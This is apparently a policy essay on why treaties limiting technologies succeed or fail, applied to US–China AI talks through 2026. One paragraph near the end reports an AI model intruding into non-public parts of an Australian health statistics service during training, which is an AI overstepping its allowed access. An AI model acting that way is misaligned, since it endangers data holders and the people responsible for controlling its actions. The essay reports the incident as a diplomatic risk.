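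Norway also borders Russia but has stayed in the treaty, and its government argued that the departures would weaken the taboo against mines. But Norway's border with Russia is less than 200 kilometres long and lies in the Arctic, while Finland's is more than 1,300 kilometres long. When a dangerous country stays out of a ban, the members most likely to leave are the neighbours who would need the weapon most.

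### What the treaties achieved while they lasted

Supporters of arms control reply that a treaty can achieve its purpose before it ends. Their best example is the INF Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdraws from INF Treaty; Missile Tests to Begin This Month*. Cameron (2019), in *The U.S. officially withdrew from the INF Treaty*, puts the American share at 846, which leaves 1,846 for the Soviet Union.

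The Soviet Union gave up modern missiles as well as old ones. It eliminated 654 SS-20s, each with three warheads, and only 155 SS-4s and SS-5s, designs from the 1950s. The SS-20s could reach Western European capitals within minutes, and American Pershing II missiles could reach targets in the western Soviet Union just as quickly, so leaders on both sides would have had very little time to check whether a warning was real. That danger was much lower for about three decades. Even after Russia cheated, American intelligence estimated that it had only four battalions of the 9M729 missile, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Post-INF Treaty Crisis*.

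The benefit is now fading. Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024, and the United States has sent ground-based launchers for missiles of similar range to the Philippines. But both countries needed years to develop and build these weapons.

New START's benefits are easier to reverse. It limited deployed warheads, so a government could comply by taking warheads off missiles and storing them. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the treaty for the United States, told senators in February 2026 that if the Americans began putting warheads back on missiles, Russia could do so faster.

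## Which explanations fit all the cases

Governments negotiated the fourteen agreements below to limit what major powers could do with a technology. Only five still bind every major power the negotiators wanted to include: the Outer Space Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Montreal Protocol, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Kigali Amendment. The two versions of the seabed mining rules appear separately because they had different results.

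| Agreement | Who bore the cost | Organised interests | Limited uses not yet developed? | Could others check? | Main rivals bound by its terms? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Both superpowers, lightly | Little opposition | Yes, but of little value | Mostly | Yes | All three joined |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | States with germ weapons | Little opposition | No | No | Yes | All three joined; Soviet Union cheated |
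| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Both superpowers, lightly at first | Little opposition | Yes | Yes, by satellite | Not North Korea | US left in 2002 |
| Moon Agreement, 1979 | Future space miners | Space enthusiasts and aerospace firms opposed | Yes | Hardly discussed | Yes | All three stayed out |
| Seabed rules, 1982 | Countries able to mine | Mining firms disliked the terms | Yes | Yes | Yes | US refused to sign |
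| INF Treaty, 1987 | Both superpowers | Little lobbying | No | Very well until 2001 | Not China | Russia cheated; US left in 2019 |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | CFC makers and users | Industry mostly in favour | No | Fairly well | Yes, with later deadlines for some | All three joined |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Chemical firms, states with stockpiles | Industry in favour | No | Large stocks, yes | Yes | All three joined |
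| Seabed rules, 1994 | Countries able to mine, at lower cost | Industry and US Navy in favour | Yes, with fewer limits | Yes | Yes | China and Russia joined; US did not |
| Nuclear test ban, 1996 | States with little test data | No industry; former officials opposed | Yes, new warheads | Large tests, yes | Yes, once all 44 ratify | Not in force |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Industrial countries | Industry mostly opposed | No | Fairly well | China had no limits | US refused |
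| Biological protocol, 2001 | Drug firms, biodefence laboratories | Drug firms opposed random visits | No | Poorly | Yes | US refused |
| New START, 2010 | United States and Russia | Little lobbying | No | Well until 2020 | Not China | Russia suspended it in 2023; expired in 2026 |
| Kigali Amendment, 2016 | HFC makers and users | Industry in favour | No | Fairly well | Yes, with later deadlines for some | All three joined |

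Support or opposition from organised interests fits the results best. Three of the four agreements with strong industry support succeeded, and all four that companies opposed failed, if the drug firms' partial objections count as opposition. But companies usually support treaties that place little burden on them, and those treaties tend to place little burden on the whole country, so industry support is partly a sign that a treaty was going to be easy anyway. Lobbying also can't explain why, of the six agreements that no large industry cared about, two succeeded and four failed.

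Whether an agreement limits future uses of a technology explains the outcomes nearly as well. One of the six agreements with such limits succeeded, compared with four of the other eight. The one success, the Outer Space Treaty, suggests that major powers refuse to give up a future use only once they think it may be valuable. A power can also change its mind after joining, as the United States did about missile defence after thirty years in the ABM Treaty.

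None of the four agreements that failed to bind an important rival has lasted or been joined by all the powers it needed. Paul Scharre, a political writer excerpted in BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, argues that arms control was easier in the Cold War because only two great powers had to agree. The INF Treaty and New START support his argument, since China's missiles weakened American interest in both.

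### What the two matched pairs rule out

Comparing two similar treaties is more informative than tallying cases, because features they share can't explain why one succeeded and the other failed.

The United States had already given up both chemical and biological weapons, so possible future uses don't explain why it accepted the chemical treaty but rejected the biological protocol. Lobbying and verification both differed between the two cases, and verification explains more of the American refusal. Some of the difference may also come from the president, since Clinton won approval for the chemical treaty and Bush rejected the biological protocol in the same year he rejected Kyoto.

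Neither verification nor future uses explains why the United States joined the ozone treaty but not the Kyoto climate treaty. Lobbying and national cost remain as explanations, and cost explains more. The president's party doesn't explain the difference, since Reagan, a conservative Republican, ratified the ozone treaty, while Clinton, a Democrat, never sent Kyoto to the Senate.

Each of the three explanations therefore fails to fit at least one case. Verification can't explain Kyoto, or why the Senate showed no more interest in the test ban after the monitoring network was built. Lobbying is consistent with both pairs but not with the 1994 seabed rules, which American industry and the Navy supported. Future uses don't distinguish the treaties in either pair, although they do distinguish the Outer Space Treaty from the Moon Agreement.

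More of the cases fit the explanation that a major power joins a treaty when it expects other countries' restraint to be worth more than what it gives up. It gives up more when the technology has a promising future use, and it gains less when compliance is poorly checked or rivals are exempt. Lobbyists change what politicians believe about both the gains and the losses. But this explanation can be made to fit any outcome afterwards, so a case supports it only if someone estimated the costs beforehand, as the Environmental Protection Agency did for ozone, or if records show what the government wanted at the time.

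### Majorities, blocking minorities and timing

The cases also reveal three causes that have little to do with the technology.

One explanation is that countries with nothing to lose from a treaty can outvote the countries it would burden. Most of the countries that voted for the 1982 seabed rules could not mine the seabed, and the UN General Assembly adopted the test ban over India's objections. This could not happen with the ABM, INF or New START treaties, because each had two negotiating parties and both had to accept every clause. The ozone treaty and the 1994 seabed rules reduced the problem by giving large consumers extra weight in votes.

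Another cause is a minority of US senators who dislike international bodies whatever their rules. They stopped the Law of the Sea Convention even after other governments had rewritten its mining chapter. But this opposition is not fixed. More than half of Republican senators voted for the Chemical Weapons Convention, although it sent international inspectors into American factories. Those who voted for it could point to industry's support and to conditions the Senate had helped to write.

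Approval also depends on timing, especially on which president asks for it. *Ratification Premium*, an article about hawkish and dovish presidents, argues that doves can still get arms treaties approved by making side deals with other politicians. The votes fit this fairly well. Nixon and Reagan won almost unanimous approval for the ABM and INF treaties, while Obama won a narrower vote for New START after promising to spend heavily on modernising nuclear weapons. Clinton had no comparable deal when the test ban came to a vote. George W. Bush is an obvious exception, a hawk who supported the Law of the Sea Convention but never got a vote on it.

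### When an inspection deal is possible

The best formal account of verification is *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019). Two rivals that build weapons to match each other often end up where they began, only poorer, so both should prefer a deal. The paper argues that deals are rare because inspectors who can go anywhere also learn things that would help the other side in a war. Fear of cheating doesn't fully explain the rarity, because a state could prove its honesty by allowing such inspections.

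A deal must therefore give inspectors enough access to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what they have learned than keep the deal. No deal is possible if deterring cheating requires more access than that. The published model has two states bargaining over many rounds, but a single round with invented numbers shows how it works.

Let *t* be the chance that inspectors catch a state that cheats. Suppose a state gains 60 by cheating undetected and loses a deal worth 40 if caught. It will stay honest if 60 × (1 − *t*) is no more than 40 × *t*, which means *t* must be at least 0.6.

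Now suppose greater access also exposes more secrets. The inspecting state could gain 50 × *t* by using them, and the deal is worth 40 to it as well, so it keeps the deal only if *t* is at most 0.8. Any level of inspection *t* between 0.6 and 0.8 satisfies both sides.

If the inspected sites hold more valuable secrets, so that exploiting them yields 80 × *t*, the upper limit falls to 0.5. No level of inspection now works, although both states would still gain from a deal. There are three ways out:

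- **Watch from outside.** If satellites and spies alone catch 60 percent of cheating, nobody needs to open a base. Coe and Vaynman call this a "closed" deal.
- **Make cheating less tempting.** If the gain from cheating falls from 60 to 20, *t* only has to reach one third. A limit of a hundred warheads needs less inspection than a total ban, because a few hidden warheads would matter less.
- **Reveal less per inspection.** A sensor that shows only whether a missile is banned could bring the value of the exposed secrets back down from 80 to 50.

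The model also implies that if inspections expose no useful secrets, a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat. If the gain from cheating were 1,000 instead of 60, inspectors would need to catch about 96 percent of cheating, but the inspected state would have no reason to refuse inspections that thorough.

Coe and Vaynman test this on Iraq's weapons programmes, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. These arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. In their most striking case, Iraq had suspended its banned programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, most often at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the service that guarded him. The CIA had placed spies in earlier inspection teams while the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction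 as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

The INF Treaty is less clear evidence than Coe and Vaynman suggest. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that it couldn't accept them itself. By 1987 both governments thought a narrower system was safe enough. Better inspection design was part of the reason, but the Soviet leadership had also decided that its generals were mainly hiding waste and incompetence. The leaders had changed much more than the secrets had. Vaynman's later book gives politics more weight, arguing that leadership changes and unrest can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026).

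Critics of arms control point to an obstacle that comes before inspections. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, doubts that hostile states will limit weapons they consider critical to their goals. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues more mildly that both sides must be open to a deal in principle before inspections matter. The cases support the milder claim. The United States, for example, left the ABM Treaty even though satellites could verify compliance.

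### Which technologies are hard to inspect

Nearly every weapon has a civilian counterpart, so *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) uses two variables to explain why inspection is harder for some technologies than others. The first is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. A battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship, but many military drones look like commercial ones. The harder it is to tell them apart, the closer inspectors have to get.

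The second factor is integration, meaning how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. A visit to a drone factory could reveal designs and production methods for many other products, while a visit to a uranium plant reveals little beyond nuclear work.

They coded 24 technologies, some in more than one period, for a total of 29 cases. Their two variables concern weapons, but the same idea extends to mining and pollution if "military or civilian" is replaced with "banned or permitted". The entries marked with an asterisk are extensions of this kind, including nuclear tests, which they don't code separately from nuclear technology.

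| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Early spacecraft (Outer Space Treaty); long-range missiles since 1970 (New START); large nuclear tests*; lunar mining*; seabed mining* | Missile defences (ABM); shorter-range missiles (INF); warships; CFCs and HFCs* |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Chemical weapons; nuclear fuel production | Biotechnology since 1953; carbon dioxide emissions* |

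Vaynman and Volpe expect the best prospects for agreement in the top left. They call the bottom right a "dead zone" and also put cyber weapons and modern spacecraft there. Their evidence on spacecraft is good. The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons. A vehicle that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and Soviet negotiators kept asking for the ban to include the American Space Shuttle. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify and that inspections might expose sensitive information.

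Chemical weapons don't fit neatly, because armies have little use for them but industry uses related chemicals very widely. This helps explain why chemical companies accepted inspectors but fought for rules to protect their trade secrets.

The two theories give different reasons why the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze on long-range missiles in 1964 but limited them in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the missiles themselves had changed. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union launched spacecraft and tested missiles with the same rockets from the same pads, but by 1971 its missiles stood in silos that looked nothing like a space centre. Both changes happened, and it is hard to say which mattered more.

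Lunar mining, seabed mining and large nuclear tests, in the top left of the table, are the biggest problem for the theory. They should be among the easiest activities to regulate, yet at least one major power refused each treaty. So the two variables predict how hard inspection will be, but they are a poor guide to whether governments want the treaty. Vaynman and Volpe don't claim otherwise, since they hold politics constant. They also count the Biological Weapons Convention as support for their theory because it has no inspections. That is reasonable, but it makes their claim about the dead zone hard to disprove, since a treaty there counts in their favour whether it fails or passes without inspections.

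### What larger samples show

Statistical studies cover far more treaties, though in less detail. Kelley and Pevehouse's *An Opportunity Cost Theory of US Treaty Behavior* covers 352 multilateral treaties that the United States had signed. Presidents sent 320 of them to the Senate, and the country ratified roughly three quarters of the total. Refusal is therefore the exception, though the exceptions include some of the most important treaties.

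They then found that presidents were slower to send treaties to the Senate when their party held more seats in Congress, though one might expect the opposite. A typical increase in the party's share of seats added nearly 25 percent to the wait, or about a year. Once in the Senate, treaties moved about 40 percent more slowly outside presidential election years. Those that needed new domestic laws also took about 40 percent longer.

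Kelley and Pevehouse attribute this to limited time. A president with a friendly Congress would rather pass a health law than a treaty few voters have heard of. Their theory also explains how fewer than 34 senators can stop a treaty just by threatening a long debate. At times more than two thirds of the Senate supported the Law of the Sea Convention, but Richard Lugar complained in 2009 that leaders of both parties wouldn't spend floor time on treaties like it. Ideology still mattered, since a more conservative chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee meant longer delays. The Monkey Cage's *Why Has the Obama Administration Secured So Few Treaty Ratifications?* (2012) gives both explanations. Republican opposition to international agreements had risen, which made a president's effort more important.

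The study leaves out treaties with a single partner, so its findings don't cover the ABM, INF or New START treaties. It also measures delay better than outright rejection, such as the test ban's defeat in a vote.

Whether treaties work once states have joined is a separate question. Steven Hoffman and colleagues published the largest review of the evidence in 2022, which he describes in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Over ten years, his team searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects with numbers. They could combine results from only about 82 of these, one of the researchers told Nautilus. Treaties on trade and finance mostly achieved their aims, while those on security, the environment, human rights and other subjects had no measurable effect on average. Of the design features studied, which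 included complaints procedures, oversight and transparency, only enforcement was associated with better results.

This is weaker evidence against arms treaties than it sounds. Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* covers only treaties among more than two countries, which excludes most nuclear arms control. It converts results to Z-statistics, which show how clearly an effect differs from zero but not how large it is. Many such studies also compare members with non-members, which shows no effect if a treaty changes how both groups behave, as the test ban may have done. An average can also hide a clear success such as the ozone treaty. The finding on enforcement does fit the ozone treaty's trade limits, although states may accept enforcement more readily when they already want to cooperate.

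States obey most of the treaties they join, but the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that most treaties ask for little that states wouldn't have done anyway. They were answering scholars who had concluded from the high rate of compliance that enforcement hardly matters. They measured a treaty's "depth" by how far it makes a state depart from what it would otherwise have done, and argued that deeper treaties create more temptation to cheat and so need stronger enforcement.

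Several of the successes here are shallow by that standard, including the bans on germ weapons and on bombs in orbit. But major powers do sometimes accept deep treaties. The INF Treaty required the Soviet Union to give up modern missiles, and the ozone treaty ended a profitable industry. Both treaties had unusually strong inspections or penalties.

### The limits of fourteen chosen cases

Most of these fourteen agreements are famous, several because they failed, so they are not a random sample. Three quarters of signed treaties are ratified, so a random sample would contain many more successes. It would also contain far fewer treaties that mattered to the balance of power.

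The opposite bias may be more serious. If Coe and Vaynman are right, most failed attempts never produce a treaty, because governments can see in advance that no inspection system would work. Studying only finished treaties would then make verification seem less important than it is.

There are also too few cases to separate the causes. Five yes-or-no factors can combine in 32 ways, so fourteen agreements can't cover half of the combinations. The cases aren't independent either. The Moon Agreement and the seabed rules share a principle and many of the same supporters, and Jesse Helms held up three of the treaties. Anyone judging whether a burden was "light" or a future use "of little value" also knows the outcome, which could bias the judgment.

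### The Baruch Plan and the Washington Naval Treaty

Two older cases offer a small check on these conclusions.

In 1946 the United States proposed that the United Nations take control of nuclear technology. The proposal grew out of the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, an American government study. An international authority would own and run the mines, refineries and reactors that produced bomb material, and would inspect civilian plants. Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan, added a rule that no country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its own bombs only after the controls were working.

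The Soviet Union refused the plan. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. Those that study this episode attribute the outcome to growing Cold War hostility, secrecy, fears for sovereignty and American domestic politics. According to one, Moscow saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance.

The Baruch Plan had nearly every feature associated with failure. It would have required the Soviet Union to give up a weapon it had not yet built, while the United States already knew how to make one. It would also have put foreign inspectors in a very secretive country and removed the veto in an organisation where the United States had most of the votes. Lobbying doesn't help to explain the result, since the best-organised campaigners were American scientists who supported international control. With so many possible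 causes present at once, we can't tell from this case which of them mattered.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a better test. It bound all the main rivals (Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy) and limited battleships, a weapon whose value everyone understood. The treaty held for over a decade. The US Senate approved it 74–1, even though shipyards stood to lose a great deal of work.

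The treaty had no inspections and hardly needed any. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear of any new one. But only inspectors could have monitored armies and aircraft, since a factory could switch from airliners to bombers. Britain resisted such inspections in the early 1930s for fear of revealing its military weakness, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". The powers never agreed to limit armies or air forces, as Coe and Vaynman's condition predicts.

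Battleships were as easy to count in 1912, when Britain and Germany tried to negotiate limits and failed, as they were in 1922, when the Washington Naval Treaty was signed. Ease of counting therefore doesn't explain why the treaty came when it did. Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, attributes it to a change in what the governments wanted. By 1922 Britain could no longer afford the naval arms race, and the United States had little need for a bigger navy.

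## What the United States and China have accepted on AI so far

As of December 2026, no AI treaty bound both the United States and China. Each had signed one that the other had not joined, and both had endorsed several political commitments that limit neither country.

| Instrument | Legal form | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hague call to action on military AI, February 2023 | Political commitment | Accepted | Accepted |
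| American declaration on military AI, 2023 | Political commitment | Wrote it | Stayed out |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Political commitment | Accepted | Accepted |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Political commitment | Accepted | Stayed out |
| Council of Europe convention, September 2024 | Treaty | Signed, not ratified | Stayed out |
| Seoul blueprint on military AI, September 2024 | Political commitment | Accepted | Stayed out |
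| Lima statement on nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Political commitment | Accepted | Accepted |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Political commitment | Refused | Accepted |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue, August 2025 | General Assembly resolution | Let it pass, then opposed the panel | Accepted |
| A Coruña declaration on military AI, February 2026 | Political commitment | Refused | Refused |
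| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Political commitment | Accepted | Accepted |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | Treaty | Stayed out | Ratified |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Political commitment | Accepted | Accepted |

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Its convention on AI requires parties to ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States, Britain, Israel and the European Union signed on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature, and Canada and Japan followed in 2025. China took no part in the negotiations.

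Article 3 exempts most of what a major power would worry about. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, and the convention does not cover national defence. Research on unreleased systems is mostly exempt too. Each party can choose whether to apply the convention's rules to private companies or take "other appropriate measures", a choice the American negotiators wanted. A laboratory training a model more capable than any on the market would therefore have few duties under the convention.

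The convention enters into force after five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. No one ratified it in the first year. Five ratifications would bring it into force without binding the United States or China, as happened with the Moon Agreement.

China's treaty founds the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Chinese leaders have presented mainly as a way to share the benefits of AI with developing countries.

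### Summit and military declarations

At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Six months later in Seoul, China attended but did not sign the ministers' statement. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries including China signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, which the United States and Britain refused to sign. Vice President Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. A year later in New Delhi, the United States and China both endorsed a voluntary declaration, which critics thought too general to protect anyone.

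None of these texts would have required the United States to change a law or a company to change a model, so the burden of compliance can't explain why the United States accepted the New Delhi text and refused the Paris one. The Trump administration disliked what the Paris statement implied about regulation, and it had been in office for three weeks at the time.

A new president also changed the US position on declarations about military AI. The United States and China both endorsed a general call for responsible use in The Hague in 2023. The United States also wrote its own declaration, which more than 50 states have endorsed, though China and Russia have not. In September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States, accepted a more detailed "blueprint" in Seoul, but China did not. At the next conference, in A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed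 the declaration, and the United States did not.

The blueprint that China refused to endorse in Seoul called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, yet two months later Xi Jinping agreed to almost the same thing with President Biden in Lima. China was probably not objecting to that part of the blueprint. It may prefer to make such promises directly to the United States, where it gets one in return, rather than at a conference organised by American allies.

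### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created, without a vote, a 40-member scientific panel to assess the evidence on AI and an annual Global Dialogue for governments to discuss it. Neither body can make rules or inspect anything. Even so, the United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay casting the other vote against.

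China's foreign ministry said in September 2026 that the UN should be the "main channel" for governing AI, with bilateral talks alongside it (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). China gives up little by taking this position, since the UN can't compel it to do anything. The position also appeals to developing countries, whose votes China can often count on. Chatham House, a British think tank, points out that the UN generally cannot override its members on technology and that the need for consensus tends to weaken texts.

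### Autonomous weapons

The talks closest to producing binding limits concern autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under a 1980 convention on conventional weapons, which all three major powers have joined. The members decide by consensus. In November 2026 they agreed to start drafting rules but did not settle whether the rules will be legally binding.

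The Science Diplomat reported that experts have two years to write the text. The United States had wanted five years and a non-binding agreement, and Russia also opposes binding rules. Both had voted against a resolution urging faster progress, which a General Assembly committee passed 156–5 in November 2025.

China has said since 2018 that it would support a ban on autonomous weapons, but in 2022 it defined the weapons it finds unacceptable very narrowly. The definition covers only weapons that operate with no human involvement from start to finish, cannot be stopped once launched, and can learn on their own in ways that exceed human expectations. Few generals would want a weapon they couldn't switch off, so China could join a ban on these terms without giving anything up. The superpowers made a similar concession in 1967, when they banned nuclear weapons in orbit, which they had little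 use for.

The Geneva decision is weak evidence that any major power will accept limits. The United States and the Soviet Union allowed the Moon Agreement to be adopted by consensus but never signed it.

### From Geneva to Beijing

The United States and China held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), from China's Fudan University, reports that the talks stalled when Trump returned to office and nobody scheduled a second round.

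Trump and Xi revived talks on AI in Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. On the way home, Trump said they had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as criminals and terrorists. On 19 May, China's foreign ministry confirmed only that the leaders had agreed to start a dialogue between governments. It did not mention a protocol, and neither government had published an agenda by late May.

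Bessent's version would require little of either government because it targets third parties, so it is probably the easiest place to start. But it leaves out the threat each country fears most, the other country.

Part of the push came from Mythos, an AI model unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Anthropic, an American AI company, had given a limited group of users access to it in April. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes in DigiChina's specialist forum, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, that Chinese officials first treated Mythos as American hype or an excuse to restrict access. She says they then began to worry that American companies would keep such models from China while Chinese telephone and transport networks remained exposed to them.

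### The September agreement

The two countries' trade negotiators discussed AI before the next summit, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. When Xi visited Washington on 23–25 September, the leaders agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents.

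The United States and China issued separate texts instead of a joint one. The American version is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes its passage on a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and notes that, by the American account, both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese version, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and never uses "super intelligence". The two versions otherwise match closely. Both provide for an exchange of views on risks and benefits, another meeting in or by November, and a bilateral channel for incidents.

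The disagreement over the name matters because it affects which incidents the channel covers. "Super intelligence" usually means AI far more capable than people, which does not describe a chatbot or a drone. Under that definition, the channel may cover nothing at present, but it could cover almost anything involving AI if the phrase is only Trump's preferred word for AI, which is how American officials use it.

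Neither text defines an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Nearly two months later, the governments had still not said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

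A similar incident has already affected a third country. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models got into non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service in June 2026, during internal training and testing. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, officials in Beijing could hardly have told from the intrusion alone whether it was an accident or an American operation. A prompt warning would have helped, but only if OpenAI had noticed the intrusion and told the US government, and the government had been willing to admit it.

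The United States and the Soviet Union were more specific, though a nuclear incident was easier to define. They set up their hotline in 1963, and in 1971 they agreed to notify each other at once of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk a war.

American officials also moved quickly to limit the dialogue's scope. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump said at the September summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. But Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). China's published summary didn't include such a comparison.

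### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent described their agreement on military AI to CNBC in two ways, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The second version is narrower, because it would leave smaller attacks to machines.

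China's published account contains neither version. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", with no mention of armed forces. Such summaries leave a great deal out, so the omission doesn't prove Bessent wrong, but it leaves one American official's interview as the only evidence of the understanding. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

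The word "involved" would need the most explaining. Suppose a computer proposes 100 targets and an officer approves them all in an hour. The officer has been involved in every decision, but has spent an average of only 36 seconds on each. A foreign government observing the strikes could not tell how long the officer had spent, or whether there was an officer at all. Compliance with the Lima statement on nuclear weapons is nearly as hard to check, but the statement concerns a single decision that both governments already reserve for their leaders.

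Accepting the Shenzhen understanding would also require little change in US policy, because a Pentagon directive first issued in 2012 already calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The understanding is therefore very shallow, in the sense Downs, Rocke and Barsoom used for treaties.

### Chip controls in the same month

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those Chinese customers can rent in overseas data centres. Bessent saw no conflict between the restrictions and the military understanding. He was right on that narrow point, because a country can keep humans in command whichever chips it uses.

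But the chip controls are meant to keep China behind, and they affect Chinese companies far more than the dialogue does. They have changed several times. In May, according to Fudan University, the Commerce Department approved sales of Nvidia's H200, a chip below the company's best, to about ten Chinese companies. Each could buy up to 75,000, or about 750,000 in all. The conditions included giving the US government a share of the revenue and sending the chips through the United States for testing. Chinese officials worried that this would give the United States a chance to tamper with them, and Nvidia had delivered none by late May. In November Bessent said Chinese orders were still scarce because China wanted to build its own chips.

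Each government therefore suspects the other's motives over hardware that both can examine. According to the Fudan analysis, chips are the most readily verifiable test of sincerity in the AI talks. By that test, the two countries were further apart at the end of November than in May.

### What American companies want

American AI companies and their investors spend heavily on politics, mostly to influence domestic law. Leading the Future, a campaign fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million. It supports candidates who want light national rules in place of stricter state laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, an opposing group that backs candidates who favour stronger safeguards.

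No comparable campaign against an AI treaty exists, probably because there is no treaty to oppose. The aerospace companies bought their advertisements only after diplomats had finished the Moon Agreement. If a serious text appeared, opponents of state laws could quickly redirect their money and staff against it. They would have more to protect than the aerospace companies did, because nobody was making money from the Moon in 1980. Chatham House cites industry estimates that put the largest cloud companies' capital spending at $527 billion for 2026 alone.

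However, the companies would not all be on the same side. Anthropic and OpenAI have both called for cooperation with China on safety, while refusing to serve customers there and urging the United States to protect its lead, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development. He wrote that pacing it worldwide would "require cooperation with China" and that the United States should keep restricting China's access to chips, whereas Nvidia would rather sell chips to China.

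Like DuPont in 1986, Anthropic has a commercial reason to want any limits to apply to foreign rivals too. DuPont could sell substitutes for CFCs, but a company whose main product is the most capable model available has no obvious substitute to sell.

An AI agreement has no bloc of supporters like the one that backed the Chemical Weapons Convention. Chemical manufacturers no longer wanted to make nerve gas, whereas AI companies still want to make what a treaty might limit. No existing agreement would shut AI companies out of a market for ignoring it, and they have no trial inspections by foreigners to learn from. Banks and power companies might gain from an agreement on AI-assisted attacks, because criminals would target their networks, but they have not organised a campaign for one.

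### Security officials and safety campaigners

The people in Washington most likely to object to a treaty in its early stages are officials who want to keep the American lead. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said after the May summit that it would be "dumb" to sell China technology it could copy and use to leapfrog the United States. Bessent, who leads the American side of the dialogue, called staying ahead "of utmost importance" and said the United States could hold talks because "we are in the lead". A weakness of that argument is that if a country will negotiate only while it is ahead, the country behind has a reason to catch up first.

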